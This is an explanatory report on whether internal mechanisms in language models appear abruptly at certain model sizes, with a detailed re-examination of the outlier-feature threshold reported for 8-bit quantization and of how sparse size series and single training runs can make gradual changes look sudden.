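# Evidence for claims that a mechanism appears abruptly at a particular model size

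## What the claim says and why it matters

Researchers who study the inside of language models sometimes report that a mechanism is missing from small models and appears suddenly once models reach a certain size. Others use these reports to guess what larger models will contain, including models that no one has trained yet.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It stores what it learns in its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Model size is the number of parameters. Developers who increase size usually also increase the number of training tokens, which is the amount of text used in training, and compute, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) that training takes. "Scale" covers all three, so readers can easily mistake a result about scale for a result about size.

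Researchers usually measure training progress by the pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Perplexity, another common measure, is the exponential of this loss. A model family is a group of models released together under one name, with broadly the same architecture and training recipe. Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, for example, includes models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Family members that differ in size and, ideally, in nothing else form a size series, and a claim about size needs evidence from such a series. Each member normally comes from a single training run with one random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

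Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the layers as reading from and adding to a shared channel. A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Within a layer, attention heads mostly carry information from one token position to another, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that stands for one property of the input or of the coming output. A circuit is the subset of parts and connections that is enough to produce the model's behaviour on one task. The best-known circuit has two attention heads and continues repeated text. When the text is A B C A B, one head supplies each position with the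 token before it, and the other uses this to find what followed B the first time and copies C.

### Behaviour and mechanism

A behaviour is something the model does, such as answering correctly. A mechanism is the set of internal parts that cause the behaviour in a way we can describe. Two models can give the same answers by different computations, so a correct answer is weak evidence about which computation produced it.

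Li and Webb (2026) show in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* that models can reach similar accuracy through different mechanisms. They trained small transformers on patterns of the form ABA or ABB. The model saw one complete example made of arbitrary tokens, then the first two tokens of another, and had to supply the third. One way to do this is to represent the abstract rule (repeat the first token, or repeat the second) independently of the particular tokens. To test whether a model did so, Li and Webb used a causal intervention. They replaced the average activations that mark one rule with those that mark the other, and counted how often the answer switched to the one the opposite rule would give. Then they varied the training data so that a growing share of tokens appeared only as A or only as B, which lets a model rely on memorised associations.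 The intervention switched the answer in 98% of trials when there were no such tokens, and in almost none when all tokens were of this kind. Accuracy on new problems from the same distribution stayed near its maximum throughout.

A model can also fail a task and still have parts of the mechanism for it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found this in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* for features that represent a planned word. Finding the relevant information inside a model is not enough to show that it has the mechanism, because a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations) can detect information that the model never uses.

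### Where the idea came from

The claim about mechanisms grew out of an older claim about behaviour. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reported that a language model's loss falls predictably with size, data and compute, while its performance on a particular task may jump abruptly. The loss follows a power law, a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, over several orders of magnitude. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, however, stays below 1% in the models under 6 billion parameters and reaches 80% at 175 billion. In a series of Google models that write programs, the share of correct programs rose from 6% to 13% when size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very little gain over the previous two orders of magnitude. Ganguli and colleagues explained how both patterns can hold by comparing a single task,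 which is a tiny part of everything a model outputs, to a single day's weather, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average. They added that it was not clear when or why the jumps happen.

The name came the same year from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Two things about this definition matter for what came later. It concerns abilities, which are behaviours, and leaves open what happens inside the model. It also does not require a sharp rise. Wei and colleagues do describe a sharp pattern, with performance near chance up to a critical threshold and well above it afterwards, but they offer it as what the curves look like. An ability that climbed from nothing to 80% in small, even steps across four orders of magnitude would satisfy the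 definition just as well. (Whether the sharp pattern came from the models or from the way people scored them soon became a dispute of its own.)

*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) remarks that people commonly use "emergence" without committing to any claim about internal mechanisms. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) tries to address this by counting an ability as emergent only if the model acquires a structure underlying the data and its uneven progress on the ability goes along with learning that structure.

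Complexity scientists raise a more basic objection. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) defines emergence as a reorganisation of a system that lets a new, coarser description predict its behaviour, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow without tracking molecules. This reorganisation need not be abrupt, and a jump in test scores cannot by itself establish it. By contrast, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) argues that neural networks do show genuine emergence, much as physical and biological systems do. This report leaves the disagreement over the word open, but Krakauer and colleagues are right that suddenness and internal reorganisation are different and need separate evidence.

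### The five parts of the claim

A typical claim has the form "mechanism M emerges abruptly at size N". It contains five separate assertions:

1. M is absent from models smaller than N.
2. M is present in models larger than N.
3. The change from absence to presence happens within a narrow range of sizes.
4. Size is the cause of the change.
5. The same will hold for models that no one has examined yet.

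The first two apply Wei and colleagues' definition to mechanisms instead of abilities. All five depend on the choice of models and measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, includes this dependence in its account. It treats emergence as a statement about a sequence of models and a specified observable, and holds that an apparent jump in the observable does not by itself prove a new mechanism.

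It is hard to show that a mechanism is absent from a model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) looked for the circuits that models use to write to and read from a memory. It switched off the ten most important features of each circuit and compared the damage with that from switching off random features. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the difference was indistinguishable from zero for both writing and reading, although the model answered about a third of the questions correctly. The circuits may be absent, but they may also be weak, or the model may answer by some route the test did not cover. It is also hard to compare circuits that are present in models of different sizes. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the effect of switching off the writing circuit stopped growing at about 20 features, while at 8 and 14 billion it kept growing, so a test that always removes ten features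 captures a different share of the circuit at each size.

Narrowness needs a number. Let N₁₀ be the size at which a measure of the mechanism reaches 10% of its final value, and N₉₀ the size at which it reaches 90%. The transition width, in factors of ten, is

w = log₁₀(N₉₀ / N₁₀).

A rise that spans 1 to 10 billion parameters has a width of 1 order of magnitude, and one that spans 1 to 2 billion has a width of about 0.3. If the measure is still climbing at the largest model, its final value is unknown, and treating that model as the end of the rise will usually make the transition look narrower than it is.

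A change is abrupt relative to a forecast if its width is smaller than the size step the forecast covers. For a developer who has studied models up to 10 billion parameters and plans one of 100 billion (a step of 1), a mechanism with a width of 0.3 could go from almost absent to almost complete between the last model studied and the next one, with no warning in the measurements. For a developer who plans to go only from 10 to 15 billion (a step of about 0.18), the same mechanism is not abrupt, because the developer would probably see a model partway through the change.

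Even a steep curve does not show that model size is the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that most model families raise compute roughly in proportion to parameters, so plots against either look alike. Parameters and compute don't always rise together, though. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its earlier model Gopher but used similar compute. Training data alone can also produce a large change. In one comparison, Li and Webb kept model size and vocabulary fixed and raised the number of rules in the training data from two to ten, and the share of answers that their intervention switched rose from 5% to 95%. If the larger models in a family had also received more varied data, the same change would have looked like an effect of size.

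The step to unexamined models requires the most evidence, and it is the one forecasters need. Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed, since better data may produce it in a smaller model. In their survey, GPT-3 rose above the floor on one arithmetic benchmark at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA did so only at 68 billion. There is no obvious reason to expect the sizes at which mechanisms appear to vary less across model families.

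### Sudden in training, sudden in size

A mechanism can also appear suddenly during a single training run, at a fixed model size. This is a different finding, but people often confuse it with a jump across model sizes.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, an openly released model family, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. In runs that learned the task, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. The mechanism appeared at the same time, since copying the attention patterns of a few heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it recovered most of the improvement. But the timing of the jump varied randomly between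 runs of the same size. Some runs of the smaller models had not learned the task by the end of training. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

Each run changes suddenly, but model size affects the share of runs that succeed and the average time they take, and those can change gradually. A sharp step in a training curve is therefore no evidence for a sharp step across sizes. Every run also has to stop somewhere, and a small model that would have formed a mechanism a little after its last training step looks the same as one that could never form it. Li and Webb saw something close to this in models with small vocabularies, which first solved the task without the abstract rule and developed the rule long after their accuracy had converged.

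### What goes wrong in a forecast

Regulators have become interested in such forecasts. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, the European Commission has discussed a proposal under its code of practice for general-purpose AI that would require developers to estimate when future systems may exceed the highest risk tier their existing models have reached.

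A false claim of abruptness and a missed jump both damage such an estimate. Suppose people believe that a mechanism for hidden planning appears abruptly at 14 billion parameters, when it actually develops gradually from 1 billion. They will assume smaller models lack it and skip the tests that would have found it partly formed. They may also stop extrapolating from small models, though extrapolation would have worked in this case. And if the threshold was a product of one model family's training recipe, a safety rule tied to that parameter count will exempt a smaller model trained on better data. If people instead assume smooth growth and miss a real jump, they will expect a slightly stronger version of a familiar model, and the developer will reuse safety tests designed for models that lacked the mechanism. Ganguli and colleagues warned about this case, in which harmful capabilities may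 appear in large models that smaller ones do not have. Neither assumption is safe as a default, so decisions need evidence about the particular mechanism. The amount of evidence needed depends on the use, since a forecast about a sixth model requires more than a description of five existing ones.

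## A case in full: outlier features at 6.7 billion parameters

One of the best-known claims about a sudden internal change at a particular model size came from an engineering problem. Running a model with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones roughly halves the memory it needs. In 2022, existing methods for doing this worked on small language models but failed on large ones. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) traced the failure to a handful of activation dimensions with extreme values, which they call outlier features. They reported that these features suddenly spread to every layer as models grow from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters. Other researchers have since tested enough of this claim to show which parts held up.

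### Why extreme values break 8-bit arithmetic

Each layer of a transformer holds a vector of activations for every token position in a text. Dettmers and colleagues call each coordinate of this vector a feature, but "dimension" is safer because a coordinate need not stand for anything recognisable. Most dimensions hold values between about −3.5 and 3.5. An outlier feature is a dimension whose values are 3 to 20 times larger at many positions and in many layers. One model with 6.7 billion parameters had about 150,000 such values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six dimensions.

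Quantization here means rounding to 8-bit integers. The usual method takes a group of numbers, finds the largest absolute value among them, m, and converts each number x to

q = round(127 · x / m).

Multiplying q by m/127 converts it back, so the recovered values are spaced m/127 apart. In an example from Dettmers's blog post about the work, the largest of nine activations in magnitude is −2.11. The spacing is about 0.017, and the numbers come back almost unchanged. Adding a tenth value of −67 increases the spacing to 0.53, so −0.10 and −0.23 both come back as 0, while −0.28 and −0.38 both come back as −0.53. The one large value destroys most of the information in the other nine, and such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

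Giving each token position its own m doesn't solve the problem, because nearly every position has a large value in the same dimension. Dettmers and colleagues instead multiplied the outlier dimensions separately in 16-bit precision and the other 99.9% of values in 8-bit. This let them run models of up to 175 billion parameters without a loss in performance, a result that doesn't depend on the claims discussed in the rest of this section.

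### How they counted

In their analysis, a dimension counts as an outlier feature if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6, does so in at least 25% of the layers, and affects at least 6% of the token positions. They chose the magnitude cut-off because perplexity stopped getting worse once they kept every dimension with values of 6 or more in 16-bit precision. The cut-off is the same for every model, although *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a 6σ rule, which would adjust to the spread of each model's activations.

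Dettmers and colleagues tuned the other two cut-offs so that the rule would find exactly one outlier feature in their smallest model. The paper gives that model's size as 125 million parameters, but the cut-offs match the figures for OpenAI's 117-million-parameter GPT-2, whose single outlier appears in exactly 25% of layers and 6% of positions.

This is a sensible way to decide which dimensions to protect, but it is less suited to drawing a growth curve. The cut-offs determine where the curve starts, and a dimension that is extreme in only 20% of the layers is not counted.

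### The jump compares two families

Dettmers and colleagues analysed ten models: four GPT-2 models, five that Meta trained with its fairseq software, and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. The table below gives their figures in order of perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. The last column shows the median value of each model's most common outlier.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier features | Share of layers | Share of positions | Median value |
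|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | −6 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
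| fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

The sudden shift occurs between 6.0 and 6.7 billion parameters, where the share of layers affected rises from 62% to 100% and the share of positions affected rises from 28% to 75%. (The paper's main text gives the starting values as 65% and 35%.) But the 6.0 billion model is GPT-J, and the 6.7 billion model is from the fairseq family. Different organisations trained them with different software, so the jump includes the effects of any other differences between the models as well as the 12% difference in size.

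The table gives a rough idea of how much that could be. The fairseq model with 1.3 billion parameters has outliers in 64% of its layers, and the slightly larger GPT-2 with 1.5 billion has them in 41%. That is a gap of 23 points between families, compared with 38 points for the famous jump. If model size has any effect here, it should make the gap between families smaller.

Within the fairseq family alone, the share of layers affected is 25%, 64%, 52%, 100% and 100% as model size increases. The share still rises sharply, from about half the layers to all of them, between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The paper has no fairseq model between those sizes, so the rise could occur over a small part of that range or all of it. The 2.7-billion model also scores lower than the 1.3-billion model, by 12 points for layers and 29 for positions. Each size comes from a single training run, so it is unclear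 how much of any change is due to chance. On a checklist question about error bars, Dettmers and colleagues answered that their experiments are deterministic for each model, which is true of the measurement but doesn't account for variation between training runs.

The transition width defined earlier is also large here. The share of layers is already above a tenth of its final value at 125 million parameters and still well short of nine tenths at 2.7 billion, so the width is at least log₁₀(2.7/0.125), or 1.3 orders of magnitude. The last part of the rise may still be steep, but a researcher with only the three smaller fairseq models would have found outlier features in all of them.

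Dettmers and colleagues add that the shift coincides with the point where 8-bit methods begin to fail, but their own perplexities for the fairseq models fit this poorly. With a separate m for each position, rounding raised perplexity by about 6% at 1.3 billion parameters, 4% at 2.7 billion and 6% at 6.7 billion, the size at which outliers were reported to take over. Rounding clearly failed at 13 billion, where perplexity rose by 32%, but the rise was even larger in the smallest model, at 40%. Dettmers and colleagues do place a break at 6.7 billion in the task accuracy of OPT, another Meta family, but OPT is not among the ten models in which they counted outliers.

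### Gradual against perplexity?

In the same paper, Dettmers and colleagues plotted the shares against perplexity instead of size. They saw a smooth exponential rise and concluded that it was not sudden. Perplexity also depends on the amount and quality of the training data, so on this view size is only one of several causes.

This may well be right, but ten data points give it little support. GPT-J and the 6.7-billion fairseq model are still neighbours when the models are sorted by perplexity, at 13.8 and 13.3, so the 38-point jump remains. Just before the jump, three models with perplexities between 15.9 and 13.8 are at 64%, 52% and 62%, with no upward trend. On a loss scale, half of the total rise occurs within 4% of the range that the ten models cover. Dettmers and colleagues drew the smooth line in the published figure as a spline, with nine segments for the perplexity plot and four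 for the size plot.

The ten points also don't distinguish the effect of perplexity from that of size. The share of layers affected has a rank correlation of 0.94 with falling perplexity and 0.92 with rising size. Dettmers and colleagues rely on the number of outlier features, which they say rises strictly as perplexity falls but not as size grows. The rise with falling perplexity isn't strict, because four models tie at two features and two tie at six. The number also never falls as size grows, except that the fairseq model with 1.3 billion parameters has four features and the GPT-2 with 1.5 billion has two. That exception is again a comparison between families, and within fairseq, perplexity and size put the models in the same order.

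The advice in the blog post draws on both readings. Dettmers proposes studying models of 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters and extrapolating along the perplexity curve, but also warns researchers not to generalise from models below 6.7 billion parameters to models above that size. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a gradual change ends in a phase shift, at which all layers come to use the same dimensions. However, the evidence for the phase shift comes mostly from that one pair of models.

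### Small models depend on them too

Models that have the outliers depend on them, whatever the shape of the curve. Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier dimensions, at most seven, to zero and let the change propagate through the network. Perplexity rose by 600 to 1000%, compared with about 0.1% when they removed seven random dimensions. The random dimensions hold much smaller values, so the size of the change may explain part of this difference, but a gap of several thousandfold is hard to explain by size alone.

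In the same experiment, Dettmers and colleagues also measured the average share of attention going to the most attended position. Removing the one outlier feature of the smallest GPT-2 lowered this share from 45% to 19%, and removing all seven from the largest fairseq model lowered it from 37% to 16%. The share fell in all ten models, so none of them lacks the mechanism. The smallest model relies on its one outlier feature about as heavily as the largest relies on its seven. Larger models have more of these outlier features, and the features spread more widely.

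### The same architecture with a different recipe

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, asked whether the failure of 8-bit methods comes from size or from the way people train. Meta's OPT-175B suffers badly from quantization, and BLOOM-176B, an open model of almost the same size, suffers much less. Those two differ in too many ways to explain why. So the group, most of it at the AI company Cohere, trained models from scratch with one architecture and varied four choices:

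- weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step;
- dropout, which switches off random units during training;
- gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient behind each update;
- the 16-bit number format, either fp16 or bf16, of which bf16 covers a wider range of magnitudes.

At 410 million parameters they saw very little loss from quantization, so they ran the comparison at 6 billion, training each variant for up to 75,000 steps. They then rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits and averaged the change in performance over eight tasks. With weight decay at 0.1 the models lost 0.09%, and at 0.001 they lost 1.36%. Adding gradient clipping at the lower setting removed the loss. With weight decay at 0.01, the fp16 variant lost 1.73% and the bf16 variant lost nothing. More dropout also increased the loss.

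They used the best settings to fully train models of 410 million, 6 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model's average score was 77.31 before quantization and 77.39 after. On three tasks for which they also had OPT-66B results, quantization lowered their model's score by 0.01% and OPT-66B's by about 42%.

One model with 52 billion parameters and no cliff refutes the claim that size alone produces the cliff, but it doesn't show what produced the cliff in OPT. The worst variant at 6 billion parameters lost less than 2%, so these four choices, as varied there, did not reproduce the 42% collapse. The variants were only partly trained, and these losses grew with the number of training steps, so longer runs might have come closer to 42%. The number format is a plausible cause, since Meta trained OPT in fp16 and BLOOM's developers used bf16, but nobody in this study tested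 that at OPT's size.

Ahmadian and colleagues also applied the original cut-offs, including a magnitude of 6, to their own models and found no outlier features in any of the 6-billion-parameter variants or the fully trained models. They then repeated the original tuning procedure, lowering the magnitude cut-off until the 410-million model had exactly one outlier feature, which gave a cut-off of 4.2. At that setting the fully trained 6-billion model had none, while the fp16 variant with low weight decay had six, spread over about two thirds of its layers. A third rule, which counts values more than four standard deviations above the mean, gave 55 outlier features at 410 million parameters and seven at 6 billion. The last two rules gave very different counts, but the number did not rise with size under either. None of the counts clearly tracked how much a model lost from quantization.

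### Outliers on either side of the threshold

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, used a measure without any cut-off. Let d be the number of dimensions and sⱼ the root-mean-square activation of dimension j over many inputs. Their kurtosis is

K = [(1/d) Σ sⱼ⁴] / [(1/d) Σ sⱼ²]².

It equals 1 when all dimensions are equally large and approaches d when one dimension dwarfs the rest.

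They trained two models of 7 billion parameters, just above the supposed threshold. One had the standard design, which normalises each activation vector (rescales it to a common size) before attention and before the MLP. The other used their Outlier Protected block, which drops those normalisation layers, reduces what each layer adds to the shared channel, and keeps attention from collapsing onto single positions by other means. Kurtosis rose above 600 in the standard model and stayed below 10 in the other, at about the same loss. Both models saw only 6 billion tokens, very few for their size. But in a pair of 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on 90 billion tokens, kurtosis still differed at least tenfold throughout training.

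In the same work, He and colleagues trained models of 125 million parameters, far below the threshold, with the standard design and rounded them to 8 bits. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size separately for each weight, and a high learning rate, rounding raised perplexity from 15.4 to 59.0. When they replaced Adam with SOAP, which makes a similar adjustment along directions it learns during training, rounding raised perplexity only from 14.8 to 16.4. Changing the optimiser was enough to keep the rounded model usable. Their rounding method differs from that of Dettmers and colleagues, so these increases can't be compared with those in the other paper.

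### Massive activations, a close relative

Much of the recent work is about massive activations, which are slightly different from outlier features. A massive activation is a single extreme value in one dimension at one position, typically at the first token or at a delimiter such as a full stop. An outlier feature is a whole dimension with large values at many positions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) applied the cut-offs of Dettmers and colleagues to two of Meta's LLaMA2 models and found 10 outlier features at 7 billion parameters and 25 at 13 billion. None of them was in a dimension that carries massive activations. The fairseq models of about the same sizes had six and seven outlier features, so counts from one model family don't apply to another. Both massive activations and outlier features make quantization harder by widening the range of values, and later papers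 often treat them together, but evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

With that caution, massive activations offer a much better series of model sizes. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models. It was 83 at 14 million parameters, 2,350 at 1.4 billion and 3,200 at 12 billion. The ratio climbs steeply up to 1 billion parameters, levels off, and climbs again beyond 6 billion. The second climb is the series' closest match to the 2022 threshold, but most of the growth comes before it. A common definition of a massive activation requires a value above 100 and a ratio of at least 1,000. By that definition the smallest model has none, although its largest activations stand out from the rest in the same way.

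These ratios were measured at the end of training, and they depend on when training stops. Massive activations are absent from an untrained model. At Pythia's last step, they were still growing in the middle layers but had peaked and begun to shrink in the first and last few. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) found that weight decay controls much of this. When a small model near its peak was trained further, the typical activation kept growing without weight decay and shrank with it. Across different amounts of weight decay, the peak size of the massive activation was proportional to the inverse square root of the decay, so a hundredfold cut in decay would make the peak about ten times higher.

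They also found that which dimensions become extreme depends on chance. Three Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained from different seeds, shared none of their top three dimensions. In one of these runs, the gap between the leading few dimensions and the rest grew from a factor of about 1 to about 17 over the course of training. A small group of extreme dimensions can therefore develop with enough training, even when model size is fixed. Someone who compared only finished models could easily attribute these dimensions to model size.

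In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) held size at 7 billion parameters and changed one design or training choice at a time. The largest activation varied more than a hundredfold. It was 3,818 in the baseline model and 12,275 without weight decay. An extra normalisation step after each block reduced it to 520, and a variant that normalises only part of the attention input reduced it to 92, with perplexity as good as the baseline's or slightly better. Doubling the training data improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5 and halved the largest activation. If falling perplexity drove these extremes, as Dettmers and colleagues proposed for outlier features, the model trained on more data should have had larger activations.

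Released models show no consistent trend with size either. Chen and colleagues list the largest activations at one representative layer of each model. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, they rise gently from 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters to 22,144 at 32 billion. In Google's Gemma 2, they rise from 1,656 at 9 billion to 157,696 at 27 billion, but in Qwen3.5 they fall from 956 at 9 billion to 167 at 27 billion. A researcher who studied only one family might conclude that there is a threshold somewhere above 9 billion parameters (from Gemma 2) or that larger models are safer to quantize (from Qwen3.5).

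### What survives

The claim that reaching about 6.7 billion parameters causes outlier features to spread to every layer has not held up, but the observations behind it are better supported. Models trained in the common way do develop a few dimensions with extreme values and depend heavily on them, and simple 8-bit rounding can ruin such models. In the fairseq family, these dimensions appear to spread from about half the layers to all of them between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, though this is based on only one training run per size.

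Whether the same thing happens in another model family, and at what size, depends on the optimiser, the weight decay, the normalisation and probably the number format. Rounding to 8 bits wrecked a model of 125 million parameters and left one of 52 billion unharmed, so 6.7 billion parameters does not reliably separate models that can be rounded safely from those that cannot.

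## Too few model sizes and too few training runs

The fairseq series has no model between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters and only one training run at each size. Both weaknesses are common because training language models is expensive. Either can make a gradual change look sudden or hide a sudden one.

### What a gap between sizes leaves open

Suppose a measure of some mechanism rises from 0 to 1 along a logistic curve, which starts flat, climbs and levels off. If x is the base-10 logarithm of model size,

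p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))),

where x₀ is the halfway point and k is the steepness. The curve reaches 10% at x₀ − 2.197/k and 90% at x₀ + 2.197/k (2.197 is the natural logarithm of 9). The transition width is therefore w = 4.39/k factors of ten. Real measures need not have this shape, but it is convenient because changing k alone turns a slow climb into a near-vertical step.

If two neighbouring models differ in size by g factors of ten, and the smaller is below 10% while the larger is above 90%, the results show only that the whole transition lies between them, so w is less than g. Models of 1 and 10 billion parameters could give the same results whether the width was 0.9 or 0.01. With a width of 0.01, the change could happen at 1.1 billion parameters or at 9 billion. Someone who reports that the mechanism "appears at 10 billion" is giving the upper end of the range in which the change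 could have happened.

A sparse series of model sizes will often show a jump with no intermediate value, even if the transition spans a range of sizes. If the sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale with gap g, and a transition of width w, narrower than g, is equally likely to fall anywhere, the chance that some model lands inside the transition is w/g. For example, if each model is ten times larger than the last (g = 1 in base-10 logarithms) and the transition spans about a factor of two (w = 0.3), that chance is 30%, and the graph shows a clean jump in the other 70% of cases.

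Two neighbouring models in a series can show only that a mechanism appears over a range of sizes narrower than the gap between them. Models spaced tenfold apart therefore can't show that it appears within a threefold increase, which is the range that matters to a developer who plans to triple the size of the largest model.

Gaps between model sizes can also make an uneven curve look even. Without the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the share of layers with outlier features in the fairseq family would go 25%, 64%, 100%, 100%, which looks like a steady climb that levels off. With that model included, the share dips at 2.7 billion parameters and then rises most steeply.

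### Three-digit addition as a test case

GPT-3's results on three-digit addition show how little a wide gap settles. Besides the sizes already mentioned, Ganguli and colleagues give an accuracy of 8% at 13 billion parameters. That model and the one with 175 billion, which reaches 80%, are 1.13 factors of ten apart. The steepness of a logistic curve through two points is

k = [logit(p₂) − logit(p₁)] / (x₂ − x₁), with logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

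Here k is (1.39 + 2.44) / 1.13, or about 3.4, which gives a width of about 1.3. A curve that needs a twentyfold increase in size to rise from 10% to 90% therefore passes exactly through both points of the jump. At 6 billion parameters the curve predicts 2.7%, somewhat higher than the scores of the models below that size, which were under 1%.

The same calculation applies to another of their examples, the program-writing models whose success rate rose from 6% to 13% when size doubled. A logistic curve that passes through those two points and eventually reaches 100% has a width of about 1.6, so the results are compatible with an even slower climb. Their remaining example is Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in which guessing gives 25%. Models under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the one with 280 billion scored 60%. These sizes are about 1.7 factors of ten apart, so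 we can infer almost nothing about the shape of the rise between them.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports addition results for all eight model sizes. The table below shows the results for the five largest and two curves fitted to them. One curve levels off at 100% accuracy and passes through the results for the two largest models. The other levels off at about 80% and passes through the results for the three largest. The row for 48 billion parameters is hypothetical, and marks the middle of the widest gap between model sizes on a logarithmic scale.

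| Parameters | Measured accuracy | Curve of width 1.3, ending at 100% | Curve of width 0.5, ending at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 0.55% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 2.7B | 0.75% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 6.7B | 0.90% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| 13B | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 48B | no model | 38% | 74% |
| 175B | 80.4% | 80.4% | 80% |

The wider curve predicts too high an accuracy at 6.7 billion parameters. The accuracies are multiples of 0.05%, which suggests a test of 2,000 questions, so the curve predicts about 67 correct answers where the model gave 18. The choice of test questions can't explain a difference that large. The narrower curve fits that point, but it needs an arbitrary ceiling and can't account for the few correct answers that the smaller models gave. A step between 13 and 175 billion parameters would fit the large rise as well as either curve, but it would not explain why accuracy had already grown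 from 0.9% to 8.4%.

Testing a single model of 48 billion parameters would have helped a lot in estimating the width. An accuracy near 38% would have favoured the slow climb, and one near 8% or 80% would have pointed to a much steeper one. Without that result, the width could be 1.3, 0.5 or close to zero.

Results on related tasks don't settle how steep the rise is either. For two-digit addition, accuracy rises from 11.9% to 55.5% between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, where the models are closer in size, and a logistic curve through those points has a width of about 0.6. That makes a fairly steep rise on three-digit addition more plausible. But the three-digit figures above come from prompts with 50 worked examples. With only one worked example, accuracy is 15.4% at 13 billion parameters and 65.5% at 175 billion, which gives a width of about 2.1.

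Each accuracy comes from a single trained model, and another training run at the same size might have given a different number. All of this arithmetic treats accuracy as if it depended only on model size.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much those numbers can differ. They trained small transformers on two tasks, using 250 seeds at each model size for one task and 200 for the other. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it writes the sum starting from the last digit, with hints that mark each digit's position. Training problems had lengths of at most 30 for counting and 35 for addition, while test problems had lengths of 60 and 40, so a model had to learn a procedure that works beyond the lengths it had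 seen.

At many sizes, the results on addition were bimodal. One cluster of runs got most of the long problems right and another got almost none, even though the runs differed only in their seeds. A scaling curve drawn from one run per size jumps where the runs switch from the failing cluster to the successful one, and looks smooth where they stay in the same cluster. By selecting seeds, Zhao and colleagues could draw either a curve with a sudden jump or a nearly straight line from the same counting experiment. Using the same seed number at every size does not help, because the starting weights it generates for a small model have no meaningful relation to those it generates for a large one.

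Whether a jump appears also depends on which statistic researchers plot. Suppose failed runs score 0%, successful runs score 90%, and the share of successful runs increases from 45% to 55% between two sizes. The mean score rises from about 41% to 50%, while the mode, the most common score, jumps from 0% to 90%. Roughly this happened on the addition task. The mode jumped at one size, while the mean, the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly improved gradually. A single run is more likely to land near the mode than near the mean, so training one run per size tends to reproduce the jump.

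One might suspect that the two clusters come from strict scoring, since a sum with one wrong digit counts as completely wrong. To check this, Zhao and colleagues also used an error score without any cut-off:

error = average over test problems of the largest loss on any single token of the answer.

The largest per-token loss changes continuously with the model's predictions, but the addition runs still formed two clusters when scored this way. The failed counting runs were more spread out on this score but still produced a visible bump. Strict scoring can create jumps (see the next section), but it did not create the ones seen here.

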